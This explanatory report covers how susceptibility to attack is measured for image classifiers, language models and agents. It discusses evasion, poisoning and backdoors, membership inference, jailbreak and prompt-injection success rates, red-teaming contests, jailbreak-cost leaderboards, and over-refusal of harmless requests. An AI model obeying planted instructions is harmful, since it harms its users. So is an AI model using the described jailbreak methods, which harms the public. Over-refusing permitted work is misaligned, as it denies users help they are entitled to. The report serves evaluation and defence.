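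RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the L∞ limit had 98 defended models in spring 2026. An undefended model at the bottom has 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A well-known model from 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leader, from 2024, has 73.71%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score that the list doesn't include. The table also draws on *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collected the accuracies of 186 RobustBench models.

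| Test | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | RobustBench leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | *MeanSparse* (2024) | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Wu and colleagues (2025) | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | RobustBench leader (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
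| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | *MeanSparse* (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The figures for Wu and colleagues and the two for *MeanSparse* are AutoAttack results. The *MeanSparse* figures are more doubtful because the adapted attack cut that method's L∞ scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by two to three points.

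Progress on the list seems to have slowed. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The most robust ImageNet model classifies 78.80% of them correctly, while the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same or closest available design, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points. A firm that uses a robust model therefore accepts more everyday mistakes to resist attacks that it may never face.

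A perfect score isn't a sensible target, because people don't reach one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, tested people on pictures that AutoAttack had altered. They agreed with the official label only about 90% of the time, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer showed what the label said. The study was small, but it suggests that changes within the usual limit of 8 steps can alter the right label, which the test assumes never happens. On this estimate, the best models are about 16 points short of human performance and 26 short of a perfect score. The paper also estimates that closing the gap with human performance using current methods would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 powerful chips.

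The scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform under attacks outside the chosen limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested several RobustBench models against an attacker who may change only 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, but by any amount. One of them, a small vision transformer called XCiT-S12, has a robust accuracy of 56.14% on the leaderboard, but its accuracy fell below 10% under the 20-pixel attack. Another model, trained specifically against sparse changes, kept an accuracy of about 75% under some attacks and about 35% under stronger ones, so a tester who ran only the weaker attacks would have overstated its robustness about twofold.

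*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that critics have also complained that AutoAttack's alterations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. It compared ways of building and training classifiers using a different pair of attacks, and reached nearly the same conclusions as with AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues accept a more basic limitation, that resisting small alterations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

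### Measures for poisoning, privacy and extraction

Testers measure susceptibility to **poisoning** by training the classifier several times with a growing share of poisoned data and recording how well the attack works. If the attacker wants to make the classifier generally worse, testers measure the fall in accuracy. If the attacker wants a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen label, testers measure the share of inputs with the pattern that get that label. They also check accuracy on normal inputs, because an owner would soon notice a backdoor that greatly reduced it.

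A report of, for example, 80% success with 0.5% of the data poisoned should include the size of the training set. Half a percent is 250 pictures out of 50,000 but 5 million out of a billion, and planting 5 million pictures is much harder.

Overall accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of membership inference. Suppose testers try two attacks on the records of 10,000 people in the training set and 10,000 people outside it.

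| | Members named | Non-members wrongly named | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 55% |
| Attack 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 55% |

The first attack is barely better than random guessing for every person. The second provides no useful information about most people, but when it classifies someone as a member, it is right 99% of the time. If membership reveals a disease, the second attack does far more harm.

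The usual remedy is to report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members). The second attack has a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends reporting such figures alongside AUC, a common summary that covers all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

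Even when an attack has a low false-positive rate, most of the people it identifies as members can be non-members if members are rare. If only 1,000 of a million people were in the training set, the second attack would correctly identify about 100 of them and wrongly identify about 1,000 others.

As with evasion, a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is secure. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that individual attacks can't certify privacy, and proposes a measure based on the accuracy of the best possible attack. That measure describes a training procedure rather than a particular trained model, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out how much the classifier it already uses reveals about its training data.

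For **model extraction**, the usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the attacker's copy and the original give the same answer, reported relative to the number of queries the attacker makes. Fidelity differs from accuracy because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of inputs if their mistakes fall on different inputs. Accuracy is enough for an attacker who only wants a free labelling service, but one who wants to prepare evasion attacks on the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

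Fidelity is best reported at several query counts, not as a single ratio of fidelity to queries. If a copy reaches 80% fidelity after 1,000 queries and 90% after 10,000, the ratio makes the shorter attack look about nine times as effective, although the longer one produces the better copy.

### Why no common unit joins them

All these measures produce percentages, which makes them look easier to combine than they are.

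| Attack | What the percentage counts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs that keep their correct label | Size of the alteration |
| Poisoning | Inputs that get the attacker's label, or accuracy lost | Share of training data poisoned |
| Membership inference | Members the attack identifies | False-positive rate |
| Extraction | Inputs on which the copy matches the original | Number of queries |

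There is no natural way to weigh, for example, a point of robust accuracy against a point of true-positive rate, so any weights would reflect one owner's priorities. A hospital might accept much weaker resistance to evasion to keep its patients' records private, while a company that sorts parcels might not care about membership inference at all.

Making a model less susceptible to one attack can also make it more susceptible to another. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that training a model against evasion can make it more sensitive to individual training examples, and so easier to attack by membership inference. Croce and colleagues found that this doesn't happen to every robust model, so an owner would have to measure susceptibility to both attacks.

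### Attempts at a single index

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) applies the Security Posture Score to medical prediction models. The score is a weighted combination of four parts. Two concern evasion, one concerns membership inference, and one concerns calibration, for example whether about 70% of the patients given a 70% risk have the predicted outcome. Six test models scored between 55.60 and 90.41.

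In such a score, high results on some parts can hide a low result on another. With equal weights, a model that scored 90 on three parts and 30 on membership inference would average 75, the same as a model that scored 75 on all four. A hospital choosing between them would need to know about the low membership-inference score. The score also omits poisoning and extraction, and it includes calibration, which matters to doctors but doesn't measure resistance to attack.

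The component tests are also rather weak. Eniolade acknowledges that attacks using repeated small steps are much stronger than the single-step attack in one evasion test, and that the membership test may underestimate leakage. Eniolade takes the weights as given and says nobody has independently validated them.

The score is reproducible. When Eniolade gave AI agents the written instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly. This shows that the instructions are clear enough to follow, but different testers can get exactly the same score even if it isn't very meaningful.

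*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) gives each type of attack its own risk score instead of computing a single total. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, a particular kind of attacker, and how bad it would be to lose privacy, integrity or availability. Software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments to score and rank the types of attack. The hospital and the parcel company could therefore get different rankings for the same classifier, as they should. Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real applications and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analysis.

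These scores measure risk, which includes the damage an attack would do, so they don't measure susceptibility alone. The success rates also come from other people's models. If the owner retrained the classifier to resist evasion, FRAME might adjust its estimate based on the questionnaire, but it wouldn't detect whether the retraining had worked. FRAME is better suited to deciding which attacks to test first than to replacing the tests.

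## How is the susceptibility of a language model or agent measured?

Testers of image classifiers can limit how far an attacker may alter a picture, but text has no natural limit of that kind because an attacker can write anything. Testers of language models therefore attack them many times and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. The same model can have very different rates depending on what the tester counts as one attack and how many tries the attacker gets.

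### What the attack success rate counts

Suppose testers try two jailbreak techniques on ten harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, using each technique once on each request. Technique A gets answers to four requests, and technique B gets answers to two others.

| What the tester reports | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Best single technique | 4 of 10 | 40% |
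| Requests that at least one technique unlocked | 6 of 10 | 60% |

An attacker who picks a technique at random has a 30% chance of success with each request, while one who tries both will get 60% of the answers. The average success rate also depends on the mix of attacks, so adding two old techniques that never work would halve it to 15% without making the chatbot any safer.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one attempt. Someone who needs ten messages to break a model has a success rate of 10% if each message is an attempt, but 100% if the whole conversation is. Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in breaking AI models, counts each message. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports contest totals of 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. Those attempts came from 4,508 people, of whom 1,179 (26%) broke a model at least once.

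Jailbreaks can succeed much more often when the attack runs over several turns of conversation. VentureBeat reports that when the testing firm Promptfoo attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, included no equivalent figure.

An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the unit, the number of tries, the choice of attacks, and how a judge decided what counted as success.

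### How repeated attempts change the rate

Suppose each try at an attack has an independent 5% chance of succeeding on any task in a test. One try per task then succeeds on 5% of tasks on average, and at least one of ten tries succeeds on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose instead that the attack succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. The average for one try is still 5%, but ten tries succeed on only about 10% of tasks, because repeated tries don't help on the other 90%.

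More generally, if task *i* gives way with probability *p*ᵢ on each independent try, the expected share of *m* tasks broken within *k* tries is

ASR(*k*) = (1/*m*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

For a given one-try average *p*, the average success rate after *k* tries is highest when all tasks are equally vulnerable, which gives 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. It is lowest when attacks always succeed on some tasks and never on the rest, because extra tries then add nothing and the rate stays at *p*. A one-try average of 5% can therefore mean anything from 5% to 40% after ten tries.

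Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fall between these extremes. The rates come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Tries | Measured | If every task were equally weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten tries but badly wrong for 100, because in more than a third of the cases the attack kept failing for much longer than it would if every try had an equal chance of success. Calculating the 100-try rate from the one-try rate would therefore have greatly overstated the danger, though relying on the 4.7% alone would have understated it by more.

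Testers don't need a separate experiment for each number of tries. If they make *n* tries at a task and *c* succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* of those tries includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 2 successes in 20 tries, the estimate for five tries is about 45%. Testers calculate this for each task and then average over the tasks.

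An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, notes that an attacker can send the same hostile e-mail to a thousand inboxes. If it works on one assistant in a thousand, the attacker can expect about one leak, even though each firm received only one message. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring when the attacker doesn't care which firm's files leak.

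### What zero successes can show

If every attack fails, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no successes in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. If 30 attacks all fail, this limit is about 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight failures.

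Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that no prompt injection succeeded against the browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios count as 129 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3%.

An earlier test of Claude Opus 4.8 also used 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each, according to VentureBeat. If the Opus 5 test had the same design, it included 1,290 attempts, and 3/*n* would give an upper limit of 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment are not independent, since an attacker who fails once on a page will probably fail there again, so it is more cautious to use the number of environments as *n*.

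The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. For the later Fable 5.1 browser test, Anthropic generated the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. A new kind of attack could succeed often even if every attack in such a test failed.

### Gray Swan's jailbreak rates

Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test safeguards against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan tries jailbreaks on 54 models, some in a single message and some over several, and publishes the "chance of a break within one attempt". These are results for three models that it added in November 2026:

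| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The one-attempt rule makes the models easy to compare, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually keep trying until the developer notices and closes the account. By the formula above, an attacker who made ten independent tries at each chemical-weapons task could succeed on between 1.4% and 13% of them with GPT-6.2 Astra, and between 5.7% and 44% with Gemini 4 Neon. Those ranges overlap, so the order of the two models could in principle change.

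Gray Swan keeps its test items private because developers could otherwise train on them, deliberately or by accident, and distort the results. This also prevents outsiders from inspecting the items. Gray Swan supplies testing to some of the developers it rates, including Anthropic.

### Why refusals of harmless requests belong beside the attack rate

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

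Even a low over-refusal rate affects many people, because most users are harmless. Suppose a model refuses 90% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is malicious. In 100,000 requests, it refuses 90 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones.

A good test for over-refusal uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a process. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that contains both such requests and unsafe lookalikes. The lab now marks XSTest as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes well between the best models.

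*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmful and harmless requests more closely. Experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and for each one a harmless prompt on the same subject. One adversarial prompt asks for a modernised version of a famous robbery, including how the robbers get past today's security systems, while the harmless version asks only for an account of the original robbery.

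For each adversarial prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer would help a criminal. A panel of AI models uses the questions to score each answer, so the result is an average risk score from 0 to 100 rather than a plain success rate. The models in the 2025 results are old, but the pattern is still instructive:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
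|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of the four, but it refused about one harmless request in five. Many organisations would reasonably have preferred o1, which refused about one in twenty and had a risk score less than eight points higher.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future*. The index is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The firm adapted four public evaluations, including FORTRESS, and added its own test of whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used.

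As with the Security Posture Score for medical models, the total can hide a weak result. For example, if refusals of harmful requests counted double in an ordinary average, a model that refused everything would score 67. A model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would get the same score, although it would be more useful and much less safe.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs freely downloadable models without any safety classifiers. This is realistic because a criminal who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. However, the index therefore compares complete products with models alone, and its ranking doesn't measure how susceptible a downloaded model is once a company has added its own safeguards.

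The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out subjects where the right answer depends on judgement or context. That makes the scoring less controversial, but a high score may be a poor guide to how a system handles requests like the code repairs in the Fable 5 dispute, where the same help can serve an attacker or a defender.

Anthropic tests requests closer to that boundary. It gave its coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as help with writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times, without the additional safeguards that may protect its products.

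| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Opus 5 completed more of the permitted work and refused less of the malicious work than the other three models. The differences among those three models' refusal rates are too small to be meaningful, since a different response to a single request could change a model's rate by 1.6 points.

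### When an attack on an agent succeeds

A chatbot can cause harm through the text it writes, but an agent can also delete files, send money or run code. Testers therefore usually count a prompt injection as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action. An agent that writes "I will forward the file" and then uses the wrong e-mail tool has not leaked anything. Another agent might send the file and mention only the summary it was asked for. Testers can judge both cases correctly by checking the outbox of a simulated mail system, but could misjudge both if they only read the agent's reply.

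Under this rule, an incompetent agent can look secure. If it cannot reliably find and send a file for its user, it will often fail to do so for an attacker too. A more capable successor may have a higher attack success rate simply because it is better at completing the attacker's task.

AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, helps to separate security from incompetence. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, and 629 security tests that combine those tasks with hidden malicious instructions. It records three rates:

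- how often the agent completes the user's task when nobody is attacking;
- how often it completes the user's task under attack, without doing anything the attacker wanted;
- how often it carries out the attacker's task.

Suppose one mail assistant leaks a file in 5 of 100 attacked tasks and safely completes 90. A second leaks a file in 1 but safely completes only 40, because it stops whenever a message looks odd. Judged by attack success rate alone, the second is better, even though it fails to do its job most of the time. A firm would probably choose the first and remove its permission to send files to strangers.

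In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a study that used AgentDojo to test how easily an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be hijacked. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team of experts then developed new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected the weakness of the existing attacks.

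The institute also added more serious malicious tasks, such as running hostile code, copying out a large set of files and sending phishing messages automatically. Results varied widely by task, so an average could hide the results that mattered most. A 20% chance of getting an agent to run hostile code may be worse than an 80% chance of getting it to send a harmless message.

Allowing 25 attempts raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have broken nearly all of them. Some cases were evidently much more resistant than others, as in the later results for Opus 4.5.

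### Public red-teaming contests

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. Public contests pay many people to do this, so they produce a wider variety of attacks than a small team is likely to invent. The Decoder describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, the average success rate was 12.7%, and every agent failed at least once in every category of attack.

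A later contest, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), focused on indirect prompt injection. To succeed, attackers had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user. This test is stricter than AgentDojo's and more realistic for attacks such as fraud, where a user who notices may still have time to stop a payment. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that attacks succeeded against every model.

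The finding that every model broke shows that an attack is possible on each one, but not which model is safer. With that many attacks, even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 27 breaks.

Average rates from contests are also hard to interpret, because participants choose what to attack. Participants seeking prizes may concentrate on the easiest target or send hundreds of small variations of an attack that has already worked, either of which would raise the rate. Beginners who send thousands of hopeless messages would lower it. The fall from 12.7% in the earlier contest to 2.8% in Gray Swan's recent totals doesn't show that models have become four or five times as secure, because the contests differed in their tasks, their participants and what they counted.

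Comparisons within one contest are more reliable. In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan hides the models' names from participants, so reputation has less influence on which models they focus on. Its contests increasingly target agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the version launched in October offered $300,000 in prizes.

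### Prompt-injection results in system cards

Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a fixed benchmark, which Anthropic now uses in its system cards. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios that cover coding, using software tools, and controlling a computer through its screen. Gray Swan chose 1,804 contest attacks that had worked well across several models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

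For the same card, Anthropic had Gray Swan use Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its results, to run a harder test of coding agents. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. The table shows results without Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection.

| Model | Benchmark, 1 try | Benchmark, 15 tries | Shade, attempts that succeeded | Shade, scenarios broken |
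|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is clearly the most resistant of the three models on the benchmark, but Shade's attacks succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. The kind of work does not explain this reversal, because coding attacks on the benchmark had only a 0.3% success rate against Fable 5.1, even after 15 tries. The reversal came from the change of attacker, so the description "Anthropic's most robust model" is true of the benchmark but not of the Shade test.

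The two Shade columns also give different impressions of the same model. Fable 5.1 resisted more than 90% of attempts, yet Shade eventually broke 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). If the successes had been evenly spread, 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, so the other nine must have been much harder to break.

Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and 200 attempts might attract attention. That is a fair caveat about the 31 broken scenarios, but an attacker can practise privately on a purchased copy of the same coding agent and send the victim only the attack that worked best, so seeing fewer attempts may not protect the victim much.

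Anthropic's "probes" are an extra protection that inspects the material an agent has read and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. With the probes, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke 18 scenarios. The success rate per attempt fell by more than three quarters, but the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. The number of broken scenarios matters more to a firm that expects a persistent attacker.

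A low attack success rate can be based on very few successes. The benchmark's 0.1% for Fable 5.1 comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, and a few more or fewer would change it substantially. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran without extended reasoning in the Shade test, 0.15% of attack attempts succeeded without probes and 0.20% with them. That difference is about four successes in 8,000 attempts, and is much more likely to be due to chance than to the probes making attacks more likely to succeed.

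The tested system was also not always the model named in the table. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as too risky for Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 handles it instead. This happened in 23% of benchmark runs and about half of coding runs. Including these runs is right for a firm that buys the product, since its staff will get the same substitutions. It would mislead a researcher measuring the resistance of Fable 5.1 alone, although in this test the success rates with and without the substitution were almost equal.

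Changes to a benchmark can also alter a model's score. The Decoder reported a 15-try rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, but the September card lists 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic stopped reporting older models that participants had attacked in recent contests, because attacks tailored to those models put them at a disadvantage. Dropping these models allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new material probably accounts for most of the increase, so the July figure for one model is not comparable with the September figure for another.

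OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find flaws that those tests miss. A near-zero score on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a model can resist new attacks, though such benchmarks are still useful for checking that a new model hasn't become vulnerable to old ones.

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test, already includes it. The test puts hostile instructions into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and measures whether attackers achieve aims such as stealing data or installing ransomware. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

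| Model | ASR | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4–7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 42.9–57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

The intervals are wide enough that chance could easily explain the order of GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, but not the gap between any of them and Grok 4.5. PromptArmor, an AI security company, advertises its attacks' high success rates as a strength of the test, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. Even so, Opus 5's 10.0% is a useful corrective to its zero in Anthropic's browser test. A firm planning to use the model for office work would learn more from a test on office tasks than from a browser test, if its own assistant has similar tools and safeguards.

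## Can susceptibility be stated as the cost of an attack?

Safes have long been rated by how much work it takes to break in. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives a safe a TL-15 rating if skilled testers with common tools cannot open it in 15 minutes of working time. The owner then knows roughly how soon a guard must respond to an alarm. Cryptographers similarly rate a cipher by the number of guesses an attacker needs. A 128-bit key with no known shortcut takes up to 2¹²⁸ guesses, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

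Testers of AI systems can similarly estimate how much money, time or skill an attacker needs to break one. This may be a better way to compare unlike systems than the attack success rate, which ignores what each attempt costs. Suppose 2% of attacks on one chatbot succeed and each attempt costs $1, so a successful attack costs $50 on average. On another chatbot, only 0.5% succeed but each attempt costs 10 cents, so a successful attack averages $20 despite the lower success rate.

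An owner can also compare the price of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. A $20 attack is worth trying on a mail assistant that can open payroll files, but probably not on one that can open only lunch menus.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published prices for jailbreaking four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, pays the developer's normal charges for using the model, and does not adapt an attack after seeing how the model responds. The toolkit has 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

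FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one subject. The five subjects were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber-attacks. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per subject, then on 24 others. It ran the full set only if at least half the requests succeeded at each stage.

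| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

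The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject, but the full report contradicts this. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted all 1,500 attacks.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results in November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released newer models since the test. Gray Swan's one-attempt rates cover some of these models but don't measure the cost of an attack.

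### How FAR.AI calculated the prices

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding just one.

They imagine an attacker who picks combinations at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, enough to distinguish fairly well between a technique that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

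Cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (1/*w*) × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the quick test, and *w* is the average chance that a combination passes both tests. The last term, *r*, corrects for near-duplicates. If an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of combinations pass the quick test and 2% pass both, the cost before the correction is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44.

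The correction raises the estimated cost of an attack when the successful combinations resemble one another. FAR.AI reasons that clustered successes are harder to find than the same number of scattered ones. That would be true for an attacker who searches the possible combinations area by area. But FAR.AI describes an attacker who picks combinations at random, and that attacker is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated successes. The correction therefore probably makes the estimate too high.

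A single model's cost figures depend heavily on the method used. Cyber-attacks were Grok's cheapest subject by average spending, at $24, but they had the highest estimated cost of finding one jailbreak, $206, among the four subjects in which Grok failed. Skipping the quick test raises Gemini's median cost across the subjects from $393 to about $3,300. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

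The prices also depend on how answers are graded. FAR.AI counted an answer as a success only if three automated graders all agreed that it was. Human labels for 600 responses showed that this method missed 23.6% of the real successes. A technique that worked every time would score about 76% on average, just above the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so the same technique could score 67% and fail.

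The clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence of good safeguards than they appear, although the misses may not be spread evenly, and a jailbreak could pass, since an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. The misses give less reason to doubt the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because people found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from two of their predecessors.

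FAR.AI's prices leave out the labour of building the toolkit and the chance that a developer closes the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues recommend using the prices to compare models rather than as absolute costs. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the $58 price for Grok covers getting past its safeguards but not obtaining a working weapon.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

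The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives these times without naming the models:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
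| Two developers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
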